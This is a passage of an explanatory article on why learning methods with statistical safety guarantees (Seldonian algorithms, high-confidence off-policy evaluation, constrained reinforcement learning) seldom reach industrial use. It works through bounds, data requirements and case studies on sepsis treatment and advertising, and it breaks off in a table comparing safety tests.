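# Why statistically guaranteed safe learning methods rarely reach industrial practice

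## What a statistical safety guarantee promises

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from data instead of following one that a person wrote. The rule may sort mail, set a price or steer a robot. Developers ordinarily test the trained program and decide from the results whether it is good enough to use. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also built learning methods that come with a statistical guarantee. This is a proof that, under stated assumptions, the resulting system will meet a stated limit with at least a chosen probability. The limit might be on how often the system causes some kind of harm.

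Much of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Because the program acts on the world, its mistakes can cost money or injure people, so a guarantee about them should be valuable. The earliest methods with such guarantees are more than ten years old, but there is little public evidence that companies rely on them.

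The phone apps described in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrate the basic terms. These apps learn when to send users a health prompt, based on readings such as heart rate and reported stress. An app's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, it might send the prompt seven times in ten when the user is stressed and sitting still. A trajectory is one complete record of the situations, actions and rewards that running a policy produces, such as one user's three months with the app. Held-out data are data that the developer uses only to test or calibrate the result, not for training. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which the developer gathered the data and those in which the system runs. Health apps face it constantly, because each new group of users differs from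 the last and the technology changes within a few years.

### The general form

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), wrote the guarantee in a form general enough for most of the methods:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

An office wants a spam filter that discards at most one in a hundred genuine messages. D is the data, here all the past messages that the staff have sorted by hand. The learning algorithm, a, is a function that takes D and returns the trained filter, a(D). The function g measures harm, and a filter is acceptable if g is zero or less. Here g is the share of genuine mail that the filter would discard in the long run, minus 0.01. The office has only a sample of its mail, so it can't know that share exactly, and the guarantee has to be stated as a probability. The permitted chance of error is δ, and 1 − δ is the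 confidence level. If δ is 0.05, the formula means that the algorithm will produce a filter within the limit with a probability of at least 95 percent.

In the framework of Thomas and colleagues, the data are the only source of randomness, so the 95 percent is the minimum probability of drawing a sample from which the algorithm produces a filter that respects the limit. If a thousand offices each ran the same algorithm on their own random sample from the same stream of mail, on average at least 950 would end up with such a filter. The others, up to 50 on average, would have a filter that exceeds the limit month after month, and they could not tell this from the formula. The 5 percent is therefore the maximum chance of getting a bad filter, not the chance that a good filter occasionally loses too much mail. The share of mail that a filter may lose is set separately, by the 0.01 inside g.

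The guarantee also covers only the harm that somebody wrote into g. A filter allowed to discard one percent of genuine mail could discard every message from one small client and still satisfy the formula. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

The guarantee also assumes that future mail will resemble the mail in D. If senders change their habits, the proof no longer applies. One response is to write down the expected conditions in advance. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) does this for factory controllers with a "deployment contract", which in the paper's experiments mixes 70 percent ordinary operation with 30 percent stress conditions such as sensor noise and delay. The guarantee holds for that mixture, so it does not cover a plant that runs under different conditions.

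Some engineers would want a stronger guarantee than these. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) separates soft constraints, which encourage safe behaviour without guaranteeing it, from hard constraints, which the system enforces at every step, and places probabilistic constraints between the two. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) argues that many critical requirements are hard constraints. A car must never hit another car, and a robot holding a glass may let go only above a stable surface. A guarantee that permits some rate of failure is poorly suited to such requirements. But methods that offer hard guarantees have drawbacks too, which Zhao and colleagues list for each method. Several need full knowledge of how the system moves, which developers of learned controllers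 often lack.

### Three families of methods

High-confidence reinforcement learning starts from a policy already in use. The algorithm uses that policy's trajectories to find a new policy, and proposes it only if a statistical bound shows with enough confidence that the change does no harm. In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh published an early method of this kind, which defined harm narrowly as a fall in the score that the policy was meant to raise. The 2019 paper in *Science* widened the definition to any harm that the user can recognise and score in a trajectory.

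Constrained learning maximises a reward while keeping a separate cost within a limit. Altman set out the mathematics in 1999 as the constrained Markov decision process, and in 2017 Achiam and colleagues applied it to deep neural networks with an algorithm called constrained policy optimisation. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call this the prevalent formalism in the field. In its standard form, the limit applies to expected cost, an average over many runs, so a single run may exceed it. The standard problem also has no δ. It requires the policy's expected cost to stay within the limit, but the algorithm can only estimate that cost, and Guerrier and colleagues class approximate solutions of the problem among the soft constraints.

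PAC-style certification applies to a trained model. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the error is small with high probability. A theorem is used to derive an upper bound on the error rate for new cases from what the developer knows about the model and its data. For large neural networks, these bounds were long vacuous, meaning valid but uninformative, such as a maximum error rate of 100 percent. Informative bounds date from 2017. The same approach can bound the probability that a policy violates its safety constraints. The quality of that guarantee also depends on how tight the bound is, according to *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026).

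### What counts as adoption

"Adoption" can mean anything from a promising table in a paper to a rule that every product must pass, so it helps to grade it:

1. a published demonstration on a company's data;
2. a software toolkit that others can install and use;
3. a trial, in which the method runs on real users or equipment for a limited time;
4. routine use, in a product or in the decision whether to release one.

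Work tested only in simulation falls below the lowest level of the scale. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) offers a precedent for this kind of grading. It sorts papers into six levels, from validation only in simulation, through laboratory and field conditions, to deployment in a commercial product. It warns that its ratings rely only on reported experiments, and that many papers describe a single real-world trial.

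A company can adopt the techniques of a guaranteed method without the guarantee, for example by training with a cost limit but never computing a bound on the harm. This still counts as uptake of the research, but the resulting product has no guarantee of the form above.

Toolkits exist, at least for constrained learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) comes with an open repository that implements the major algorithms. It is much harder to establish whether anyone outside research depends on such code.

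### How common routine use is

Reinforcement learning as such has reached products. Tang and colleagues report that ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics have built it into the controllers of their four-legged robots. In the research behind such controllers, developers typically trained the policy in a simulator, varied the simulated physics at random so that the policy would cope with the real machine, and then transferred it. For commercial systems outside robotics, Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, lists eleven confirmed field systems in nine domains. They include YouTube's recommendations, Meta's bidding for advertisers, the matching of drivers to passengers at the ride-hailing company DiDi, and OpenAI's training of a language model on human preferences. Nearly all come from a handful of very large platforms and AI laboratories. Health care is absent,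 and finance appears only through tests on historical data. (Gazi and colleagues do cite recent clinical trials of health apps that learn, which would put that field at the grade of a trial.)

None of the eleven entries lists a statistical guarantee as part of the deployed method. Two come close to the constrained family. In a field trial, BCOOLER, DeepMind's controller for cooling two commercial buildings, learned under constraints and handed control back to the existing controller when it found no safe action. MuZero-RC chooses video compression settings under a data-rate limit, and its developers measured how often it exceeded that limit. In both cases the operators could monitor a safety record but had no proved upper bound on the harm.

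Meta took different precautions with its bidding system. A badly trained bidder can lose millions of dollars within hours, so the engineers did not let one learn on live auctions. According to Rawat, they collected data by making small random changes to the existing bids, trained on those records, and chose a version in a simulator. They put into production only new settings for the controller that Meta already trusted, about two dozen numbers, and checked these in live comparisons. The gain was less than 0.2 percent. The procedure uses statistics at several points, but the protection comes mainly from confining the learner to a small part of a system that already worked.

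Reviews of safe reinforcement learning are more pessimistic, as expected for a field that targets dangerous applications. Gu and colleagues judged that most applications of reinforcement learning were simulations that ignored safety, and that it had a long way to go before real-world use. The most recent assessment, by Jang and colleagues in November 2026, starts from the premise that learned policies "rarely reach production" in safety-critical processes, and blames the lack of deployment criteria with statistical guarantees. They propose such a criterion but test it only on a simulated paper mill and a simulated chemical plant, so their work does not yet reach the lowest grade of adoption.

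Zhao and colleagues also name the lack of safety assurance as a major barrier to real-world use, and Guerrier and colleagues call it a hurdle for robots. But if a missing guarantee were the main obstacle, methods that supply one should have spread at some point since 2015. Either these guarantees do not give companies the assurance they want, or the main obstacle is something else.

Several accounts from closer to practice give other reasons for the lack of adoption. *Challenges in Designing Robust RL-Based Autoscalers* (2025) describes production use of reinforcement learning for adjusting cloud computing capacity as negligible, and attributes this to changing workloads, interference from other control software, and late or unreliable measurements. Mannor and Tamar (2023), in *Towards Deployable RL*, emphasise stability, development time and cost, testability, and upkeep over a product's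 life. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) adds that in robotics, transport and supply chains, reinforcement learning has to beat established control and optimisation methods by a clear margin. Gazi and colleagues, citing a 2021 paper by Dulac-Arnold and co-authors on the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning, stress scarce interaction data and environments that keep changing. Some of these problems would also defeat a guaranteed method. A changing workload, for example, is a distribution shift, which violates the assumption on which most of the proofs rest.

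No interview or survey study of companies' use of guaranteed learning methods appears to exist, though one would settle more than any of this evidence. The nearest studies cover other topics. *Deploying Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2023) drew its list of practical difficulties from posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. *Bridging the Gap Between MLOps and RLOps* (2025), a case study in manufacturing, found little literature on operating reinforcement learning systems. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed teams that build AI agents and found that human checking was the most common form of evaluation, followed by grading by another language model. Of the teams with deployed agents, 38.7 percent explicitly compared theirs with an alternative. These results suggest which forms of evaluation developers use first, though the teams were not choosing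 among safe reinforcement learning methods.

The claim that companies rarely adopt guaranteed methods rests largely on an absence of published evidence. Researchers more often state it as background than measure adoption, and Rawat's list contains only systems that somebody documented in detail. Companies have no general duty to publish how they train or test their models, and some have commercial reasons not to. The evidence does show that routine use is not a visible norm, even among the large platforms that publish most, but it is much weaker for firms that publish little. If an insurer or a drug manufacturer ran a safety test on every model before release, those tests would not appear in any of these sources.

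## Judging a new policy from old data, and how much data it takes

Off-policy evaluation lets a developer assess whether a new policy would do harm before running it, by estimating its performance from trajectories that an older policy produced. Such estimates can be badly wrong, so a guarantee also needs a limit on the error. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) provided a lower bound on the new policy's performance that holds with a chosen probability. All three researchers had posts at Adobe, whose software selects advertisements for other companies' websites, and they wrote with that use in mind. High-confidence reinforcement learning uses such bounds to check the policies it finds.

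### From old records to a lower bound

Suppose that a health app sends a stressed user a prompt half the time, and that a proposed new policy would do so 70 percent of the time. If a record shows that the app sent a prompt, the new policy would have been 1.4 times as likely to do the same (0.7 divided by 0.5). If the app stayed silent, the new policy would have been only 0.6 times as likely to do so. The importance weight of a trajectory is the product of these ratios over all its steps. Three prompts in a row give a weight of about 2.7, and three silences a weight of about 0.2. The developer multiplies the return of each trajectory, meaning the total reward in it, by this weight:

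X = R × q(a₁|s₁)/p(a₁|s₁) × … × q(aₖ|sₖ)/p(aₖ|sₖ)

R is the return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and k is the number of steps. The new policy takes action a in situation s with probability q(a|s), and the old one with probability p(a|s). Trajectories that the new policy would produce more often than the old one get more weight. The formula doesn't include the probabilities of users' reactions, because a given reaction to a given action is equally likely under both policies and its probability cancels out. The developer therefore doesn't need a model of how users behave, and the average of X over many trajectories still converges to the new policy's true expected return.

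The importance-weighted estimate may converge very slowly, because each trajectory's weight is a product of many ratios and can be enormous. A few rare trajectories may have weights in the hundreds or thousands, and a given data set may contain none of them or more than its share. The usual inequalities for bounding an average work poorly here because they subtract a penalty proportional to the largest possible value, even if no observed value came close to it.

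Thomas and colleagues solved this by capping the weighted returns, replacing every value above a chosen threshold c with c. Capping never raises the average, so a valid lower bound for the capped data is also a valid lower bound for the new policy. An upper bound for the capped data may not be valid for the new policy, which matters when the aim is to keep a harm below a limit. Thomas (2015), in the dissertation *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recommends reversing the score before the weighting in that case, so that a high return means little harm and the developer again needs a lower bound.

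The last step applies an empirical Bernstein inequality, which takes the scatter of the data into account. With a single threshold for all n trajectories, the result is

μ ≥ Ȳ − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here μ is the new policy's expected return, Ȳ is the average of the capped values and V is their sample variance. The first penalty reflects the scatter, and the second reflects the largest value that a capped return can take. A high threshold inflates the second penalty, while a low one cuts away too much of the average, so the best choice lies somewhere between.

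The developer can't use the same data to find the best threshold and to compute the bound. The theorem holds only for a threshold fixed in advance, and trying many thresholds and keeping the best result would favour lucky errors. Thomas and colleagues therefore used one twentieth of the trajectories to choose the threshold, c, and computed the bound from the rest. They called their method of choosing c ad hoc, but a poor choice loosens the bound without invalidating it.

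### How tight the bound was in tests

The first test used mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must back up one slope to gain the speed to climb another. The average weighted return over 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps was 0.191. The table gives the 95 percent lower bounds calculated from the same data using four inequalities.

| Inequality | Lower bound | What the penalty depends on |
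|---|---|---|
| Empirical Bernstein with capping (the 2015 method) | 0.154 | the chosen threshold |
| Anderson | 0.055 | the largest value observed |
| Empirical Bernstein without capping | −129,703 | the largest possible value, divided by n |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 | the largest possible value, divided by √n |

The last two bounds are negative, and since no return can be lower than zero, they are vacuous. The largest weighted return in the data was about 316, but in principle one could have exceeded a billion, and assuming a possible range of about 1.5 billion reproduces both negative bounds. The best threshold was near 100, which makes the second penalty in the formula less than 0.01.

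For the second test, the team trained a simulator on data from the website of a Fortune 50 company with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. Each trajectory covered up to 20 interactions with one user, and in each interaction the policy chose between two classes of advertisement. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the new one 0.086, about 12 percent more. The lower bound on the new policy's score exceeded the old policy's score only after 2 million trajectories, when it reached 0.077. Thomas and colleagues thought this certified gain might be too small to justify the cost of switching. They generated another 3 million trajectories, which raised the bound to 0.0803, a certified gain of 5 percent.

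A site of that size gets 2 million visitors within days, but few companies have that much traffic. Even a large site has to wait for the return visits that complete a trajectory. Thomas notes in the dissertation that no one can tell when a trajectory has ended, because a user may come back after any length of time.

In another result from the dissertation, Thomas used only 100,000 trajectories to certify a rise from 0.00432 clicks per visit to at least 0.00447, when the new policy's true rate was about 0.00496. The estimator was better because it weighted each click only by the actions that came before it. But the data also came from a different company, and the trajectories had at most 10 steps instead of 20, so the twentyfold reduction in data can't be attributed to the estimator alone.

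Part of the remaining data requirement arises because the inequality itself is conservative. In Thomas's experiments, the exact bounds were allowed to fail 5 percent of the time, but their failure rate was close to zero. A company that asks for 95 percent confidence therefore has to collect enough data for a considerably higher level. Approximate bounds, from Student's t-test or from the bootstrap (which resamples the data to estimate how much an average varies), are tighter and need fewer trajectories, but their error rate only roughly matches the chosen one and can be much higher. In some of Thomas's tests with few trajectories, the tightest method often put its "lower bound" above the new policy's true performance. That method used an estimator that starts close to the old policy's performance and moves towards the new policy's as data accumulate, so a worse policy at first looks about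 as good as the one it would replace. Thomas considered this tolerable when the only question is whether the new policy beats the old, because the faulty bound seldom rose above the old policy's score.

### Why long trajectories need so much data

The amount of data needed depends mainly on how many decisions a trajectory contains. Suppose that in every situation the old policy chooses evenly between two actions and the new one takes the first about 72 percent of the time, which is a moderate change. The squared weight of a single step then averages about 1.2. These averages multiply from step to step, so the squared weight of the whole trajectory averages about 38 after 20 steps and about 83 million after 100.

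Effective sample size expresses this growth as a loss of data. It measures how many equally weighted trajectories would be as informative as the weighted ones, and is calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Because the weights average 1, it is roughly the number of trajectories divided by the average squared weight. In the example, 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps have an effective sample size of about 2,600. With 100 steps, the developer would need about 83 billion trajectories for an effective sample size of 1,000.

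Capping the weights does not solve this problem. When most of the new policy's expected return comes from a few trajectories with huge weights, capping removes most of that return from the estimate. The bound remains valid but falls towards zero.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) calls this the curse of horizon and states it in general form. If the new policy is never more than C times as likely as the old one to take an action, the number of trajectories sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to C raised to the number of steps. Over a long horizon, the method can therefore evaluate only policies that barely differ from the old one. With a single step, the number grows only in proportion to C, and Jiang and Xie report that industry does use importance weighting in such one-step problems, known as contextual bandits, for example to choose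 a news article for a reader. The amount of data required is thus a strong explanation for the absence of these bounds where decisions come in long chains, but a weak one where each decision stands alone.

### The case of sepsis

A study of intensive care shows how little of a real data set can remain usable after the weighting. Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by adjusting doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure over several days. Hospitals have many records of such cases and good reasons not to let an algorithm experiment on patients. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) took the records of 19,275 patients, divided each stay into four-hour steps with 25 possible treatments at each step, and trained a policy on four fifths of the patients. They then tried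 to evaluate it on the other 3,855.

On average, only 25 of those patients had a weight above zero. The learned policy recommended exactly one treatment in each situation, so a single departure by the doctors made a patient's record useless. The 25 were also unusual, with an average stay of 3.7 steps against 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. (Gottesman and colleagues count every patient with a non-zero weight, which is more generous than the formula above.)

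They tried four estimators and judged all of them unreliable for this problem. Two produced values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. A third ranked never treating anyone above every other policy, including the doctors' own. The only records that matched this policy came from patients who had received neither treatment, and those patients had been less ill from the start.

*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) shows the effect of the horizon directly, using the same hospital database. Sun and Tang divided the same stays into steps of eight, four, two or one hours and trained policies for each step length. On a test set of roughly 2,760 stays, the effective sample size fell from about 306 with eight-hour steps to 162, 81 and 48 as the steps got shorter. This decline is gentler than the exponential rule suggests, but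 Sun and Tang had capped the weights, made the policies partly random and selected them partly for a large effective sample. On a scale where survival counts as 100, the doctors scored 94.09. At every step length, the 95 percent interval for the policy trained and tested at that length included the doctors' score, so the data could not show that any of these policies was better than the doctors.

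### What the proof takes for granted

The formula divides by the old policy's action probabilities, so the developer must know them. Software can record them whenever it makes a choice. Doctors leave no such record, so Sun and Tang had to estimate the probabilities from how doctors treated similar patients. An error in one estimate makes the whole product wrong, and the 2015 theorem no longer covers the result. The doctors may also have reacted to something that nobody wrote down. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, explains that even unlimited data may not be enough to correct for such hidden causes.

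The second assumption is overlap, which means the old policy must sometimes take every action that the new one would take. Without overlap, the 2015 bound is still valid but less useful. Outcomes that the old policy could never produce contribute nothing to the estimate, so it errs on the low side. Estimators that divide by the sum of the weights lose this protection because they treat the matching records as representative of everyone, which is how a policy of never treating sepsis patients could appear to be the best one.

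Companies can create overlap by choosing actions at random for some users. In *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*, Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh tested the method on records from two banks' online campaigns. One campaign had about 200,000 interactions, about 20,000 of them from a random policy. The other had 4 million, 250,000 of them from a random policy. The researchers set aside part of the random data for tuning and evaluated new policies only on the rest, so more than nine tenths of the records could help train a policy but not certify it.

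The new policies had to be partly random as well. They showed the offer with the highest predicted value 90 percent of the time and one of the others the remaining 10 percent. The first campaign had seven offers, so a visitor who happened to see the favoured offer received a weight of 6.3, and the squared weight averaged about 5.7 for one visit. That average would rise to 32 for two visits and more than 180 for three. Only about 5 percent of visits were repeat visits, so most trajectories were short. More randomness would have made the new policy easier to evaluate but less effective.

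These tests reach the first grade of adoption, a published demonstration on company data. The team used the t-test and the bootstrap as well as the exact bound. A companion paper, *Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization* (Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), calls the exact method "safe but overly conservative". In September 2015, according to Thomas, Adobe's researchers were still using plots of these bounds to judge new policies and were working to transfer the technology to the product team.

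The third assumption is stationarity, meaning that users or patients respond to an action in the same way throughout. Thomas called this assumption often false and the main drawback of these bounds. It also conflicts with the need for data, because the longer a company collects trajectories, the more time its customers have to change. Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues (2017) addressed this problem at Adobe in *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems*. Existing methods adjusted only slowly after a change had happened, so the team treated a policy's performance as a time series and forecast its future values. This greatly reduced the average squared error on real marketing data. Better forecasts are valuable to a marketing team, but a low average error does not provide a bound that holds with a chosen probability.

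### Estimators that need less data

Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the variance, so a developer today would need less data than the 2015 figures indicate. Each of these methods has a drawback, usually that it requires a further assumption or answers a narrower question.

A doubly robust estimator first uses a model to predict what the new policy would earn, then uses the weighted records to correct the model's errors. If the model is good, the corrections and the variance are both small. As Rawat explains, the estimator reaches the best attainable accuracy if the errors in the estimates it relies on shrink fast enough as the data grow. This result is asymptotic, so it does not guarantee accuracy on a data set of a given size. Taufiq points out that the variance is large again when the old and new policies differ widely, because the corrections still contain the importance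 weights.

In the sepsis study, the weighted form of this estimator gave results that varied less but included its model's overestimates. The doctors' policy was worth about 30 points, and a policy under which no patient died would have been worth about 50. The model produced values as high as 70, which would have required zero deaths and stays less than half the usual length.

A company deciding whether to replace a policy wants to know how the new policy's performance differs from the current one's. The paired-policy method in *Δ-OPE* (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024) estimates that difference directly from one set of records. Much of the random error affects both policies' estimates alike and cancels. The estimated difference has lower variance than the estimate for the new policy alone whenever the variance of the current policy's estimate is less than twice the covariance between the two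 estimates. In one of the paper's simulations, separate confidence intervals for the two policies always overlapped, so they never revealed the improvement, while the paired method could detect it.

Jeunen and Ustimenko, who worked at the social media company ShareChat, also used the method on a short-video platform with more than 160 million monthly users. They trained one policy to maximise a lower bound on its own value and another to maximise a lower bound on its improvement over the current policy. In two-week live tests, the first raised the target measure by 0.04 to 0.27 percent and the second by 0.14 to 0.32 percent. The second test had more than twice as many users, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Still, both policies were trained on a confidence bound and tested on real users. The method covers only single-step decisions and requires overlap. A bound on the improvement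 also does not show whether the new policy or the current one stays within an absolute limit on harm.

Marginalised estimators address the cause of the horizon problem. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with an environment that has one situation and two actions. The old policy chooses at random, and the new one always takes the first action. After 20 steps, only about one trajectory in a million matches the new policy throughout, and importance weighting gives all the others a weight of zero. Yet every step shows what one of the actions does, so a modest data set should be enough. A marginalised estimator uses this information by comparing how often the two policies reach each situation, rather than how often they produce each complete trajectory. According to Rawat, the best attainable error then grows polynomially with the horizon instead of exponentially.

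In return, the recorded situation must contain everything about the past that affects the future, which weighting whole trajectories does not require. A hospital chart may not meet this condition, although a game board does. Gottesman and colleagues summarised each patient's condition as one of 100 clusters and repeated the clustering from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26 percent of treatments. Methods that estimate the long-run value of each action also avoid the product of ratios, but Jiang and Xie show that they need conditions of their own. It is often not enough for the family of functions they search to contain the correct answer.

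Theoretical work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly worked out which assumptions are sufficient for evaluating a policy from old data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, stresses that evaluating a policy is easier than finding the best one, because the data need to cover only the situations and actions that the evaluated policy would produce. It also describes intervals that are valid for finite samples under regularity conditions. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) proves that recorded trajectories allow efficient evaluation if the data have good coverage and the value of each action is a linear function of known features.

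*Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that both the error and the chance of failure shrink as trajectories lengthen, even if there are few of them. An earlier guarantee required a minimum number of independent trajectories, however long each one was. The newer result would suit a hospital with long records of a small number of patients, provided that the value function is a sum of simple terms of which only a few matter.

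In theory, these results remove the exponential data requirement, but they depend on assumptions that a developer may be unable to check from the same records. In September 2026, *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* still described high-confidence off-policy evaluation as "relatively underdeveloped". It proposes a bootstrap method for problems with a fixed number of steps and a finite list of situations, a much simpler setting than an intensive care unit.

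## The safety test and the option of returning nothing

A bound on performance assesses a policy that somebody has already chosen. To turn such a bound into a learning method, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, added a search for the policy and a rule for what happens when the search fails. Their procedure has four steps, which the 2019 framework in *Science* kept in its main algorithms:

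1. The algorithm splits the data into a training part (one fifth) and a reserved part (four fifths).
2. It searches the training part for one candidate that should perform well and also pass the test to come.
3. It computes a bound on the candidate's harm from the reserved part, at the confidence level that the user chose. This is the safety test.
4. If the bound is within the limit, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

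The 2015 paper defined harm as performance below a floor that the user sets, normally the performance of the current policy. All of the protection comes from the safety test and the option of returning nothing. The candidate may come from any learning algorithm, even a poor one, because a harmful candidate will probably fail the test. This is why the method reserves most of the data for the test, although developers usually use most of their data for training.

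The reserved data is still wasted if the search proposes a policy that fails the test. The algorithm therefore uses the size of the reserved part and the test's formula to predict from the training part whether a candidate would pass. Among the candidates predicted to pass, it picks the one with the best predicted performance. With few trajectories these predictions are too optimistic, and the search tends to find policies that do very well on the training part and then fail the test. Thomas and colleagues countered this by mixing candidates with the initial policy to keep them close to it. At a mixing level of 0.5, for example, an action that the initial policy takes 40 percent of the time must be taken between 20 and 70 percent of the time. The algorithm chose the level by repeatedly splitting the training part. In the mountain car exercise, this reduced the number of trajectories that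 the exact bound needed from 900 to 400.

### Why the reserved data can serve only once

Suppose δ is 5 percent and the search produces two candidates, both too harmful. If the algorithm tests both on the same reserved data and returns whichever passes, it makes a mistake when either test wrongly passes a candidate, and the chance of that can reach 10 percent. With 20 such candidates it can reach 100 percent, so there is no longer any guarantee. The algorithm can avoid this by testing only one candidate or by dividing δ among the candidates, for example by testing each of two at 97.5 percent confidence.

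The same arithmetic applies when a developer responds to a failed test by adjusting the candidate and trying again. It also applies to a series of releases, because each release has its own δ. Thomas and colleagues mention that companies commonly retrain their advertising policies every day. With δ at 5 percent, a year of daily releases could include 18 bad ones on average without violating the guarantee.

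Yet the 2015 paper recommends Daedalus2, an algorithm that reuses its test data. The original version, Daedalus, repeats the four steps as new trajectories arrive and discards its test data whenever it adopts a new policy. Daedalus2 keeps the data, which have already influenced which policies ran and therefore which candidates the search will find next, so the proof covers it only up to its first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues still preferred Daedalus2 because its test set grows with every round and they expected the caution built into the exact bound to far outweigh the bias.

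Their experiments were consistent with this. They ran Daedalus2 with the exact bound and with two approximate ones, Student's t-test and the bootstrap, which they called "semi-safe" because each relies on a false but reasonable assumption. The allowed error rate was 5 percent. With all three bounds, they observed no errors in a small grid world or a simulated advertising problem, and an error rate below 0.6 percent in mountain car. The advertising result rests on only ten runs per method, too few to show much about an error rate of 5 percent. With the bootstrap, the algorithm could certify an improvement in mountain car from as few as 50 trajectories.

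The advertising problem needed at most about 3,000 trajectories, even with the exact bound, whereas the same team needed 2 million to certify one advertising policy in its other 2015 paper. That earlier test evaluated a fixed policy that was 12 percent better than the old one. Here the algorithm could look for a policy with a larger gain, which takes less data to certify. The published graph covers returns from 0.06 to 0.2, which suggests improvements well above 12 percent. The algorithm also gathered fresh data under each improved policy, so the importance weights of later candidates stayed closer to 1, and it added all of those data to a growing test set. The records behind the simulator also came from a different company. About 3,000 trajectories can therefore be enough when the current policy is poor and the algorithm may keep experimenting on visitors, but a company with a well-tuned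 policy and a fixed archive faces conditions more like those of the 2-million-trajectory test.

### Seldonian algorithms

The 2019 paper widened the definition of harm and extended the procedure from reinforcement learning to ordinary prediction. Thomas and colleagues called algorithms that satisfy the guarantee "Seldonian", after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels who reasons about the future in probabilities. Algorithms that use an approximate bound are "quasi-Seldonian".

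In their main demonstration, Thomas and colleagues predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students in their first three semesters at university from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's on average, and the gap between the two average errors was 0.27 to 0.28 grade points on a four-point scale. The team told their algorithm to keep the gap within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. Three versions of it achieved gaps of 0.01 to 0.03, with slightly less accurate predictions overall, and never returned "no solution found". That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the team trained each version 43,303 times on practically the same data, leaving out one student each time.

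Adding an ordinary penalty on the gap to a standard regression could also work. With a penalty weight of 1.0, the average gap was 0.04, within the limit. With a weight of 0.1, it was 0.26. The user can't know in advance which weight is large enough, whereas the safety test rejects a candidate that came from a bad choice.

In a further test, the algorithm had to predict which students' grades would average above 3.0 while satisfying one of five definitions of fairness. It kept its failure rate below 5 percent for all five. Two existing fairness tools, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each exceeded that rate under at least one definition. The tools were not designed for some of those definitions, but when data was scarce, both often violated even the definitions they were designed for, while the Seldonian versions often returned nothing.

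In the second demonstration, Thomas and colleagues used a metabolic simulator to look for better settings for a bolus calculator, which tells a person with type 1 diabetes how much insulin to inject before a meal. Too large a dose can cause dangerously low blood sugar, so they required that new settings not make low blood sugar more prevalent. The algorithm drew its settings from a probability distribution and recorded the outcome of each simulated day. Because it reweighted that one draw instead of every decision in the day, each record's importance weight was a single ratio and could not become extremely large as the trajectory got longer. The algorithm compared a small set of candidate distributions on the same data and divided δ among them. In 200 trials it never increased the prevalence of low blood sugar, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. A comparison algorithm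 that only had its reward reduced for low blood sugar often made low blood sugar more prevalent.

Thomas and colleagues described these applications as "proof of principle" and warned against using the insulin algorithm directly in a clinic. Stanford News' *Stanford, UMass Amherst develop algorithms that train AI to avoid specific misbehaviors* reported in 2019 that the group was not ready to test the algorithm on people. The main grade and insulin results came from the approximate t-test version. In a synthetic example about job applicants, that version needed around 10,000 records to return a solution more than half the time, while the exact version needed around 300,000.

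### How conservative the test has to be

The exact version in that example used Hoeffding's inequality, which needs to know only the range of the possible values. For harm that either occurs or does not, a candidate passes if

measured harm + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) ≤ limit

where n is the number of test cases. Suppose that an office will accept a spam filter that discards up to 5 percent of genuine mail, reserves 1,000 genuine messages for the test and wants 95 percent confidence. The square root comes to 3.9 percentage points. The filter therefore passes only if it discards at most 11 of the 1,000 messages, or 1.1 percent.

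An exact binomial test gives the probability of seeing so few losses if the true rate were 5 percent. For 38 or fewer losses, that probability is about 4.4 percent, which is below δ, so a filter with a measured loss rate of 3.8 percent passes. Both tests are valid, but they differ greatly in which filters they reject.

| Test | Losses allowed per 1,000 messages | Chance of approving a filter that loses 5 percent | Chance of approving a filter that loses 2 percent |
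|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 11 | less than one in a billion | about 2 percent |
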